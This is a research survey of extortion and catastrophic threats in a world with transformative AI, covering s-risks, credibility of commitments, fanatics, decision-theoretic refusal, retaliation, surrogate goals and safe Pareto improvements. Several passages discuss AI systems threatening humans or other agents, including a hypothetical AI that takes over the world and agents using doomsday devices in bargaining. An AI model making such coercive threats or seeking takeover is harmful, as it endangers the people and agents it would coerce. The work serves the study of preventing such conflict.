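| A target that cares and can pay | Yes, though few people care much about artificial minds | Much the same | Depends on the target's values, but it could have far more to give |
| Safety from punishment | Partial, for nuclear states | Better for attackers who can hide | Possibly complete, for a system far ahead of its rivals |

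### Suffering on an unprecedented scale

Today's most powerful weapons kill people, which ends their suffering. Governments can keep people in misery for much longer by ordinary means. The February 2026 study *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of North Korea, where nearly half of 26 million people are malnourished and the state tortures prisoners in a network of camps. But even a government that could torture everyone alive would have only about eight billion victims, roughly a ninth of the number of land animals that meat producers killed in 2020.

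An s-risk must have many more victims, last much longer, or both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes futures in which trillions of sentient beings suffer, some of them artificial minds. If software can suffer, the number of victims depends on how many computers somebody controls. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) warns that populations of AI systems could rapidly outnumber living humans. It considers AI suffering likely only if AI is conscious, but doesn't rule it out otherwise, since suffering may not require consciousness in the usual sense.

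Narrow AI could make people much more destructive without giving them this power. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* examines eight weapons technologies that AI might improve. Bioweapons and cyberattacks are the near-term dangers. Autonomous drones, automated military command and faster weapons research come next, followed by advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit. These are mostly ways to kill people or destroy things. One of Martin's scenarios, "Hell on Earth", ends in indefinite suffering, but the cause is the spread of ruinous ideologies, not a failed threat.

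Expert judgement is little help in estimating the probabilities. Martin draws on a 2019 survey that asked researchers about five kinds of AI catastrophe, none of them specifically about extortion. The median respondent gave a 20 percent probability to "other" scenarios and rated their own confidence at 2 out of 7. Martin's own ratings are based on initial intuition and put war first among the misuse risks. Martin enters only question marks for the suffering of conscious AI.

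The power to create an s-risk seems to require transformative technology, but the technology need not act on its own. A small group could direct an obedient AI system to create one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that people have usually needed to control a state to do enormous harm, and that sufficiently powerful technology could change this.

Automation could also make the suffering last longer. A human torturer has many chances to stop, and regimes tend to weaken when their leaders die or foreign armies invade. Automated systems could keep running without anyone having to decide each day to continue.

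### Showing that the power is real

A state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by testing one, but an AI system might find it harder to prove what it can do. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* notes that AI capabilities are difficult to measure and can jump unexpectedly as developers add data and computing power. A war between AI and humans would also involve new kinds of weapons, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. In an extortion attempt, a target might refuse because it underestimated the threatener, or give in because the threatener had exaggerated its capabilities.

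Threats against artificial minds also raise the question of whether the victims can suffer. A threatener could show the target a sample, but the target would see only a program's behaviour. The threat can remain strong despite this doubt if the harm is great enough. Suppose that, if the victims can suffer, the harm would be a million times as bad for the target as giving in. If the target is sure they can suffer, its critical risk (the chance of the threat being carried out above which it does better to give in) is one in a million. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that they can suffer, the critical risk rises only to one in 100,000.

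### Threats that can be carried out only much later

Anyone who threatened today to create an s-risk would be threatening to do something years or decades from now. Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a threatener cannot carry out part of a threat as proof when the harm is possible only in the distant future. A kidnapper can hurt the hostage during the telephone call, but a threatener without the necessary technology has no comparable way to prove the threat.

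A threatener also loses its motive over time, as would the AI system that threatened to kill an engineer after taking over the world. By the time it could act, the threatener may even have died, lost power or changed its mind. Suppose a group has a one in 1,000 chance of ever controlling the technology and, if it does, a one in 100 chance of carrying out its threat. The overall chance that it carries out the threat is then one in 100,000.

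A target that cares enough about the victims might find even that chance alarming. But paying would give the group more resources and so a better chance of getting the technology. So many other people could also make the same threat with little effort that the target couldn't pay them all. The target has little reason to pay to avoid a tiny chance of immense harm if the harm would be about as likely afterwards.

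Transformative AI could make such threats more believable even if it provided no new way to commit to them. A party that already had the power to carry out a threat could demonstrate it and begin the harm within hours of a refusal, while it still wanted the concession.

### How much AI changes commitment

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives commitment a larger role. The report suggests that coercion with AI-controlled weapons might become more common if threateners could credibly attach complicated demands to their threats. It adds that such a threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives threateners a reason to remove people from the decision.

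People can lose control of a decision in practice even when they have the authority to override an automated system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A target might therefore reasonably fear an automated threat even if a human officer could still cancel it.

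None of this requires autonomous transformative AI. Narrow systems could track a deadline, check whether a payment had arrived and activate a weapon. More exotic possibilities, such as an agent that rewrites its own goals and proves it has done so, arise mainly in the third setting. So the view that AI changes commitment is compatible with Clifton's concern about people using narrow tools.

### Fanatics as threateners

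Some people may be able to make a catastrophic threat believable without a commitment device. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. Fanatics often hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade. Someone who puts unlimited value on a cause may not care that they would lose more than they gained by carrying out a threat.

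The study's examples include imperial Japan, which lost its navy and air force and had its cities burned, but surrendered in 1945 only after the second atomic bomb. Interviews with failed suicide bombers suggest that many literally believe in heaven and hell, which makes them almost impossible to deter. The researchers also judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800, though they acknowledge that the death tolls are uncertain and some of their classifications are debatable. Most of these killings did not carry out a threat, so they are evidence that fanatics are willing to do enormous harm, but only indirect evidence of how they bargain.

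Fanatics have a corresponding weakness in that their threats are easier to believe than their promises, which the study calls "differential commitment credibility." If a man thinks you are evil and deserve to suffer, you will probably believe him when he threatens to kill you, but you have less reason to believe that he will spare you if you cooperate. Nazi Germany, for example, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 despite their non-aggression pact.

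A fanatic who wants to cause the suffering anyway isn't really an extortionist, and the target gains little by giving in. Sacred values also make compromise look like betrayal, so the fanatic may reject any concession. Fanaticism may therefore produce more disasters and fewer successful threats than the credibility of fanatics' threats suggests.

To find out how many people might want extreme suffering for its own sake, the researchers surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept 1,084 who passed attention checks, said they had answered honestly and gave reasonably consistent answers. One statement said that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers classed respondents as "consistent and concerning" if they met three conditions:

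- They agreed with the statement, choosing at least 5 on a seven-point scale.
- They answered "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain.
- They said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Another version asked whether respondents would themselves create a system that made deserving people suffer forever. The rates were slightly lower, at 7 to 11 percent in the first three countries and 16 to 23 percent in the other three. Support for creating hell was modestly correlated with sadism (0.25) and several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

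These numbers are disturbing but not very reliable. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the sample, and in Pakistan only 13 percent of respondents met their criteria. Even then, 51 percent of the Pakistani sample agreed with the statement about hell, but only 10.5 percent met all three conditions. The samples did not represent whole populations, the translations may have changed the meaning of some questions, and people paid to complete surveys often rush. The researchers suspect that some respondents only wanted to express disapproval of evil people.

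The survey is also only indirect evidence about extortion. Its questions were about punishing people who supposedly deserve it, whereas an extortionist may threaten innocent victims to put pressure on someone else. They didn't cover what respondents would give up to carry out the punishment. At most, the results suggest that the desire for others to suffer endlessly is not limited to a few unusual people.

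Fanatics currently control few resources. The study counts three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output. Fanatics may be willing to carry out terrible threats, but they lack the means to create an s-risk. Transformative AI could give them the means, particularly if a small group stole a system that others had developed.

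### A target that cares and has something to give

AI tools may do little to make targets more willing to pay. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts judged how much language models would help ransomware criminals. They started from a payment rate of about 30 percent and expected AI to change it marginally at most. They thought better messages and research might help the criminals slightly, but that payment depended mainly on the victim's money, backups, insurance advice and policies. This judgement concerns ordinary ransomware. An AI that could create a new kind of harm would change what the victim stood to lose.

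The threats considered here depend on whose values the harm would offend. Baumann expects an extortionist to look for a target whose values few powerful parties share. Threatening to destroy a city would anger almost everyone and might hurt the threatener too. Threatening to torture artificial minds might frighten one compassionate group while most people remained indifferent, so the threatener would face less opposition.

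An autonomous AI system could be such a target if it acted for people who cared about these minds, or if it had similar values itself. Current models seem to give little weight to threats, at least when the stakes are low. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in 13 percent of its refusals that giving in to coercion would itself be a failure.

The target must also have something that the threatener can't simply take. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* limits its analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power, because bargaining models stop applying when one side can crush the other with almost no losses. Extortion may therefore be most dangerous when several strong parties can defend what they own. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats such a future as plausible, since advanced technology or settlement in space may favour defence. In January 2026, forecasters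 on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74 percent probability that transformative AI would leave power divided among several parties. If these parties controlled large parts of the future, they would have far more to surrender than any government has today.

### Safety from punishment

Baumann suggests that the prospect of retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that an agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats at a loss to itself only if it survives the punishment that follows.

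Some states already have partial protection. North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion, but its ability to do enormous damage discourages other countries from intervening. Narrow AI might protect smaller groups by helping them build weapons secretly. In one of Martin's scenarios, drones, cyberweapons and engineered diseases become widely available to terrorists. The police can't punish attackers they can't identify. However, an extortionist has to communicate a demand and collect something, which makes hiding harder.

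Advanced AI systems might be difficult to punish even if everyone knew where the threat came from. They may have no cities, civilians or territory that an opponent could threaten. If defence is much easier than attack, other parties may be unable to stop even a fairly weak threatener. And if the victims are artificial minds, outsiders who doubt that such minds can suffer may see no reason to intervene.

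### Why the promise to stop may be harder to believe

A party far ahead in AI could easily make credible threats. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a scenario in which the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way across every form of power. They doubt that this is necessarily possible, but they observe that a state with this advantage would sacrifice almost nothing to make its threats credible, since it would have practically no chance of losing a conflict.

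Patell and Guest mainly ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to destroy its rivals. A rival that didn't believe the promise might attack before the United States secured its lead. They identify two difficulties. First, a state's behaviour while other countries can restrain it reveals little about what it would do once they couldn't. Second, its intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because existing ones become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

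A government can't solve this by spending money to prove its good intentions. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the United States $1 trillion, and that an aggressive American government would gain $10 trillion by crushing its rival later. A peaceful government would spend up to $1 trillion on a gesture that averted the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to $11 trillion, because it would also get the later gain. The aggressive government could therefore copy any gesture the peaceful one was willing to make.

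A penalty for breaking the promise would work better, but in this example it would have to exceed $10 trillion. Damage to a government's reputation probably wouldn't be enough. Voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited their country, and a dominant state might no longer care what other governments thought of it.

Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative mechanisms:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, its hosts could seize or destroy them. However, a powerful state might recapture the chips, or find their loss trivial.
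- It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could deceive the sensors and that there was no secret arsenal without the restriction.
- It could install systems that automatically disable important assets after a first strike, although a false alarm might then cause a disaster.

AI makes such arrangements harder to trust because a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor. Rivals would also need to verify that no powerful system existed in secret, which is very difficult.

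*Demonstrating Restraint* is about reassuring rivals, but an extortionist with a large AI lead would face much the same problem. It could put some of its computers where the target could destroy them, for instance, but the target would still have to worry about hidden ones. AI might help with some promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. This would help a threatener prove it had given up a particular secret, but it would be less useful to one that kept the general ability to create suffering.

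Patell and Guest become more optimistic when they drop the assumption that rivals are certain of American dominance and hostility. A rival that is unsure about both may need only modest reassurance to decide against war. An extortion target facing immense harm might likewise need only modest reassurance to give in.

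## Defence by refusing or retaliating

If Alice knows that Bob will never give in, she has no reason to threaten him, because she could only lose by carrying out the threat. A policy of refusal also discourages others from threatening him.

A policy of refusing threats needs little technology. Bob can announce it publicly so that he would lose credibility by breaking it, as the United States has done for ransom demands from terrorists. He may even benefit from being easier to predict than his opponent. An AI system that could predict Bob perfectly would know he was committed to refusing, but if he couldn't predict the system, it would struggle to convince him of its own commitment.

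If Alice commits to carrying out her threat and makes it despite Bob's policy of refusing, he has a strong reason to abandon the policy, because giving in would then be much less bad for him than refusing. If Alice foresees that he will abandon it, the policy won't deter her.

### Decision theories that recommend refusal

Under causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice, an agent compares what each available act would cause. Once Alice has made a credible threat, Bob can't undo it, so by this theory he should give in. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose an alternative in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which an agent compares what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure. If Alice predicts Bob's choice by working out what his procedure will output, a procedure that outputs "refuse" also makes her less likely to threaten him.

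A puzzle about two transparent boxes illustrates the difference between causal and functional agents. One box contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1 million in the other only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. A causal agent who sees the million would take both boxes, but the predictor expects this, so causal agents usually find the second box empty. A functional agent leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million, and so usually gets the million. A functional agent facing a blackmailer refuses for similar reasons, even though paying would now leave it better off.

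A third theory, evidential decision theory, treats an agent's choices as evidence about the world, which can make the agent exploitable without any threat. Suppose a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1 million. An honest predictor sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

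Refusal works better the more accurately Alice can predict Bob. Suppose she predicts him correctly with probability a, threatens him only when she expects payment, and always carries out her threats. If his policy is to refuse, he loses (1 − a) × $10,000 on average. If his policy is to pay, he loses a × $1,000. Refusing is better only if a exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the threatened loss were $10 million instead, she would have to be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. So refusing a single immense threat is the better policy only if the predictor is nearly perfect, unless paying would also bring further demands.

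Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory gives "insane" advice. It tells you to refuse a blackmailer even if paying $1 would save you from ruin and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Being disposed to refuse might have made the blackmail less likely, but it is too late to avoid it now. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. People already facing a blackmailer do better if they pay, but people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because fewer blackmailers approach them.

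Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of refusal by changing what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying can refuse while following causal decision theory. This resembles MacIntosh's proposal that threateners should come to want to carry out their threats. If Schwarz's approach works, a target can deter extortion without settling the dispute over decision theory.

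### Giving in just rarely enough

Bob can make threats unprofitable even if he sometimes pays. Alice profits only if the chance of payment is above one in three, so if he pays 33 percent of the time, she loses an average of $5 per threat. If she threatens him anyway, she presses the button 67 percent of the time, instead of every time as she would if he always refused, and his average loss is $7,030 instead of $10,000.

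Mikhail Samin's forum post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies this idea to several games, starting with Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers. Under that rule, a responder who is offered $4 out of $10 accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. If the probability is 83 percent, the proposer earns $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 from an even split, and the responder earns $3.32 on average instead of nothing. If the offer is only $1, the probability has to be below 5/9.

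The more a threatener loses by carrying out a threat, the more often the target can safely give in. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, −100 for a crash, and 2 from a fair arrangement. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve 97 percent of the time and still leave the committed driver with an average of 1.85, less than the fair arrangement would give.

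When threats take few resources to carry out, this approach hardly differs from flat refusal. For example, a ransomware gang may profit even if only one victim in 400 pays, so victims would have to refuse almost every time to make the attacks unprofitable. The same would apply to a threat of astronomical suffering if the threatener could cause that suffering with a tiny share of its resources.

Conceding at random also takes more commitment ability than always refusing. Bob has to know roughly what Alice could gain and lose, and Samin recommends always refusing if he has no idea. Bob then has to let a lottery decide and, if the result is to refuse, accept the loss of $10,000 without drawing again. Alice also has to believe that Bob will follow the lottery, although she can learn little about the odds from a single payment or refusal.

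The rule can also reward an unfair first offer when the proposer can make a second one. Suppose a responder accepts a 9 to 1 split of $10 half of the time and, after rejecting it, accepts an even split. The proposer then averages $7 by starting with the unfair offer, compared with $5 from starting with the even split. Samin suggests rejecting all early offers and using the lottery only for the last one. A commenter objected that a proposer may have an honest reason to improve an offer later, and the responder may be unable to tell this from a bargaining tactic.

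### Threateners that ignore the target's policy

These defences work by changing what Alice expects to gain. They can't stop her if she has already committed to the threat, or if she wrongly thinks that Bob will give in.

Samin argues that the target should respond to a committed threatener as it would to a flexible one, even if the threatener behaves like a stone with "Threat" written on it. Otherwise extortionists will learn to behave like stones. A commenter pointed out that a driver would surely swerve to avoid a boulder, which gives an extortionist a reason to look like one. Samin replied that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody created to exploit drivers who swerve. Similarly, borrowers should pay their mortgages if the bank would want to repossess the house anyway.

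Refusing extortion while yielding to natural hazards makes sense, but the target has to know why the opponent can't back down. An extortionist could send a subordinate with no authority to negotiate, or build a successor and hide the reason for building it. The target may then mistake the extortion for a natural hazard and give in. It may also make the opposite error, refusing to yield to a real hazard and suffering the harm for no benefit.

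### Whether capable agents would settle the problem

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid most such conflicts. His best argument is that an agent can't escape his rule by committing earlier, because the responder treats an unfair demand the same way no matter when the proposer made it. He also thinks two extremely intelligent agents who understood each other would probably find a way to avoid a disaster that both could foresee. Baumann adds in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that an agent might refrain from extortion if it believes others reason as it does, since its decision to extort would then suggest that others will extort it.

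DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), challenges the assumption that the threatener will adapt to the target's policy. The target refuses to adapt to the threatener's policy to avoid being exploited, and the threatener can refuse to adapt for the same reason. If each chooses its policy without regard to the other's, they are back in a game of Chicken. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk raised the same objection to Samin's post. Cooperation among potential targets might make a world without threats more likely, but other differences might favour the threatener.

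Yudkowsky's rule would prevent these conflicts if nearly all powerful agents adopted it. DiGiovanni doubts that they will, because agents that share a decision theory may still understand a situation differently or have learned to bargain against different kinds of opponents. Some may also have to make dangerous commitments before they are capable enough to work out a good rule.

Another hope is that agents will be "updateless", following the policy that looked best before they learned anything about their situation. Martín Soto argues against relying on this in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can respond to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the past self must still decide whether the agent's actions should depend on an opponent's commitments.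 If they do, the agent can avoid conflict but may invite exploitation. Agents with different initial beliefs may decide this differently and end up in conflict.

Soto also gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence will solve the problem. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a larger share. Similarly, improving a program that plays the board game Go makes it more likely to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself.

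Kokotajlo takes a position between the two. He thinks agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle threats well, and that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would usually do better than people. But he isn't confident about the AGIs people will build, which might pick up a cruder idea of rationality from their designers or early training. He adds that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited by threats, but an opponent that had already committed itself could still do terrible things to it.

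DiGiovanni, too, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, so much of the dispute is about how confident to be. The sceptics seem right that no policy a target adopts can guarantee how a threatener will respond. Yudkowsky's rule is useful against opponents that take it into account, but nobody has derived it from a complete formal theory, and a commenter on Samin's post recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem. Even if only a few agents ignored the rule, their threats could matter a great deal when each might cause astronomical suffering.

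### Retaliation

Bob can also make Alice's threat more expensive to carry out. In Baumann's example, he has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, pressing her button costs her $2,500 instead of $500 and costs him $11,000 instead of $10,000, assuming he can go into debt. To profit on average, Alice now needs the chance that Bob will pay to be above 5/7 (2,500/3,500), compared with 1/3 before.

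Bob can therefore give in more often without making threats profitable:

| Bob's policy | Alice's average result if she threatens | Chance that she presses | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$1,000 | 0% | $1,000 |
| Always refuse | −$500 | 100% | $10,000 |
| Pay 33% of the time | −$5 | 67% | $7,030 |
| Always refuse, and retaliate | −$2,500 | 100% | $11,000 |
| Pay 71% of the time, and otherwise retaliate | −$15 | 29% | $3,900 |

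The last policy deters a calculating Alice, and if she threatens him anyway, he loses much less than he would by always refusing.

Retaliation has the same credibility problem as the original threat. After Alice has destroyed Bob's money, pressing his own button would cost him another $1,000 and recover none of it. If she thinks he is only 50 percent likely to press it, carrying out her threat has an expected cost of $1,500, and she needs a 60 percent chance of payment to break even. Baumann thinks people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. The experiments on anger and punishment support this, at least when punishing costs little.

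Bob could also punish Alice for making a threat, even if she never carries it out. But others may be unable to tell whether he is preparing to retaliate or to extort them. Retaliation can escalate a conflict, and it works only against someone with something to lose. Baumann suggests making sure all future agents remain vulnerable enough to be deterred, which could be hard if some AI systems have no cities or territory to attack. A compassionate target would have to retaliate against the threatener's resources, since creating more suffering would defeat its purpose.

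### Coalitions and norms against extortion

Potential targets can form a group whose members promise to punish anyone who threatens one of them. This helps those too weak to retaliate alone, but members have to be willing to punish someone who hasn't harmed them, at their own expense. Suppose punishing Alice for a threat costs $3,000 and saves each of ten members $1,000. The group gains $7,000, but no member would punish her alone, and each would prefer that the others pay.

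Baumann describes measures against extortion as a public good. Extortion makes people worse off on average, so those who don't know whether they will be threateners or targets should want less of it, though they may still contribute too little to preventing it. Anyone confident of being a threatener has no reason to contribute, and those most vulnerable to extortion have the strongest incentive to do so.

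Defence also depends on whether people object to extortion in general or only to particular threats. Most people may not object to a threat to torture artificial minds, but a norm against extortion itself would still protect the few who care about those minds. Spreading concern for artificial minds could bring in allies, but it might also give extortionists more targets.

A group that shares the same values might benefit from dividing its resources. If Bob's $10,000 belonged to ten people, Alice could get less from each but would still face retaliation from all ten. If the ten didn't coordinate, she could threaten them one at a time, and Baumann suggests ransomware may work this way. If she threatened all ten together, each might refuse in the hope that the others would pay enough to satisfy her. Baumann is unsure whether splitting up would help overall.

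Targets can also prepare by holding resources that are useless to an extortionist, such as knowledge instead of money, or by offering trade that others would lose if they made threats.

### Fewer threats, but no less harm

Suppose 100 people have a button like Alice's. If they all expect Bob to pay, they might all threaten him, but as long as he can pay them, none has a reason to press the button. If he is known to refuse, 95 might leave him alone while five threaten him anyway, because they misjudge him or have already committed themselves. Refusal would then reduce the number of threats from 100 to five but raise the number carried out from zero to five.

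Paying still isn't a good policy, since Bob would eventually run out of money and his payments could attract more extortionists. But the policy that protects the target's resources isn't always the one that causes the least suffering. Refusal reduces suffering only if it prevents enough threats to outweigh the ones that threateners carry out because of it. When a threatener carries out a threat, such as creating suffering minds, refusal does nothing to reduce the harm, and retaliation may add to it.

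## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements in theory

A surrogate goal is meant to make a threat harmless even if someone carries it out. Bob gives himself, or an agent that bargains for him, a strong aversion to something that doesn't matter, such as a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across in Baumann's example. If Alice believes that Bob now has this aversion, she can threaten to make such a sphere instead of threatening something he really values. Bob may still give in, but if he refuses and she follows through, she only makes a useless sphere.

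### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

Clifton illustrates the idea with a small game in which Alice can threaten either what Bob really values (a default threat) or his surrogate goal (a surrogate threat).

| | Bob gives in | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Default threat | Bob −5, Alice 5 | Bob −10, Alice −2 |
| Surrogate threat | Bob −5, Alice 5 | Bob 0, Alice −1.9 |
| No threat | Bob 0, Alice 0 | Bob 0, Alice 0 |

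When Alice carries out a surrogate threat, Bob's payoff by his original values is 0. The agent bargaining for him has the surrogate goal, so it counts that outcome as a loss of 10.

Suppose Bob refuses 30 percent of threats, perhaps because he sometimes thinks Alice is bluffing, and she carries out every threat he refuses. With default threats, he loses 6.5 on average (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10) and she gains 2.9 (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2). If she switches to surrogate threats and his agent also refuses 30 percent of them, his average loss falls to 3.5 and her average gain rises to 2.93. She therefore has a slight reason to switch, and Bob loses nothing when bargaining fails.

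The target still loses 3.5 on average because he pays most of the time. Baumann therefore sees surrogate goals as something to combine with other measures against extortion. They matter most to someone mainly concerned with suffering, because payment only moves resources, while carrying out the default threat creates the suffering.

The result depends on Bob's agent giving in about as readily as he would have. If it refused 31 percent of surrogate threats, Alice would average 2.86 and would do better with default threats. If it always gave in, she would earn 5 per threat, and Bob would become a more attractive target. Baumann's ideal is a "threatener-neutral" goal, which makes threatening Bob neither more nor less profitable. Threateners might punish Bob for a change that hurt them, and they would aim the punishment at what he really values.

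*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes this neutrality as an advantage over committing never to give in, which harms the other party. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong his bargaining position is, because his agent only has to treat the two kinds of threat alike.

Alice must also believe that the surrogate goal is real. If she doesn't, she will make the default threat, and Bob will be about as badly off as he was without the goal. Baumann points out that Bob's agent still cares about what Bob originally valued, so it will respond to default threats as before.

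### Choosing what to be threatened with

A surrogate goal shouldn't distract its owner from its other goals. Platinum spheres of that exact size hardly ever occur, so Bob's agent would have little reason to spend effort preventing them. The goal could also stay inactive until somebody made a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from trade, which philosophers have struggled to do since Nozick.

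The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the original one. If Bob wanted to protect his own life and chose "prevent murder" as his surrogate goal, Alice could attack both by threatening to kill him. She might also threaten two unrelated goals together to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests an aversion that grows with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead.

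Keeping the surrogate goal neutral over time is harder. Advances in mining might make platinum spheres easy to produce, or industry might use up the platinum. The costs also differ between threateners. Ideally, anything that made the original goal easier or harder to attack would have the same effect on the surrogate goal.

People who care about the same thing also have to coordinate their surrogate goals. For example, a threat to kill Bob puts pressure on his whole family. If each relative adopted a different surrogate goal, Alice could no longer pressure them all with one surrogate threat, so she might go back to threatening Bob's life. The relatives would do better if they all adopted the same surrogate goal, but each might be tempted to choose a less common one that attracts fewer threats. People who all want to prevent suffering in artificial minds would have the same problem.

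Yudkowsky, who independently came up with a similar idea, objected that the trick undermines itself. Once Bob's agent really cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to delete that goal or protect it with another surrogate. Clifton worries that a chain of surrogate goals could make the target give up far more resources, since each new goal has to be more attractive to threaten than the last. If each step in the game above cut Alice's cost by another 0.1, carrying out her threats would cost her nothing after 19 more steps.

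Baumann thinks the agent could avoid this by committing not to change its goals again, for instance by caring about keeping them. He admits it isn't clear how to implement such a commitment. An updateless agent might not need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking surrogate threats seriously.

Other agents could behave as if they had a surrogate goal without having one. DiGiovanni calls the required property concession equivalence and defines it using a cost ratio, α. Bob's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, he is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost Alice α times as much to carry out. In Clifton's game, α is 2/1.9, or about 1.05.

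If Alice trusts Bob's policy completely, α needs to be only slightly above 1. If she has doubts, a larger α can compensate her for the risk that he will ignore the surrogate threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off as before and someone better off. People may fail to agree on one because they disagree about what would happen otherwise. For example, two drivers in a game of Chicken could avoid a crash by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. But if each is confident that the other will swerve anyway, neither will accept the coin toss.

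A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this disagreement because it is at least as good for everyone as whatever would have happened without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for games that people play through representatives. By default, each person tells their representative to play the original game as well as possible, but they can jointly instruct the representatives to consider only some of the strategies and to value the outcomes differently.

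The owners don't need to know how their representatives will play, or even to assign probabilities to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two main assumptions:

- A representative never chooses an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other players do.
- Representatives play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure and differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

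Suppose the new instructions create a game with the same structure as the old one, and each outcome is at least as good for every owner as the outcome it replaces. The owners can then adopt the new instructions without knowing which outcome they will get.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a more general definition, using programs that can read each other's code. Let p be the list of programs that the players would otherwise use, and let U_i(p) be the resulting payoff to player i. A transformation f, which turns these programs into new ones, is an SPI if

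U_i(f(p)) ≥ U_i(p) for every player i and every p,

and at least one player does strictly better for at least one p. The improvement is "safe" because the inequality has to hold for every p, including programs that make foolish or incompatible demands.

A surrogate goal is approximately a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). If Alice switches to a surrogate threat that is slightly easier to carry out, and Bob responds to it as he would to the original threat, neither of them is worse off, whatever Alice demands and however often Bob refuses. The SPI is only approximate because Alice might demand very slightly more when her threat is easier to carry out.

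### Simulated conflict and renegotiation

Another kind of SPI replaces a real fight with a simulated one. Clifton describes two countries in dispute over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, a war would inflict losses worth 30 on each, and both accept that the first country would have a 60 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 30 to the first country and 10 to the second. If they instead hold a lottery that gives the first country a 60 percent chance of getting the territory and the second a 40 percent chance, the lottery is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second. Each keeps the same chance of getting the territory but avoids the losses from war.

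DiGiovanni's research agenda treats this as an example of renegotiation. Each party commits to bargain as it otherwise would, but also to propose a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails. If the proposals match, the parties adopt that outcome.

In the agenda's example, agents A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50 percent share of those values. B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Since their demands add up to more than 100 percent, the device goes off.

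With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80, but both propose that, if neither gives way, they will each try to take over without using doomsday devices. They still end up in a conflict, and one of them may lose badly, but they avoid the worst outcome. B keeps its original threat against anyone who doesn't use a renegotiation program, so agreeing doesn't weaken its position.

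### When each side would agree

Everyone does at least as well if they all adopt the same SPI, but some parties may still not want to adopt it. DiGiovanni identifies three dangers. A party that also adopts the SPI might bargain more aggressively because of it. A party that rejects the SPI might bargain more aggressively against those who have adopted it. The parties might also insist on different SPIs.

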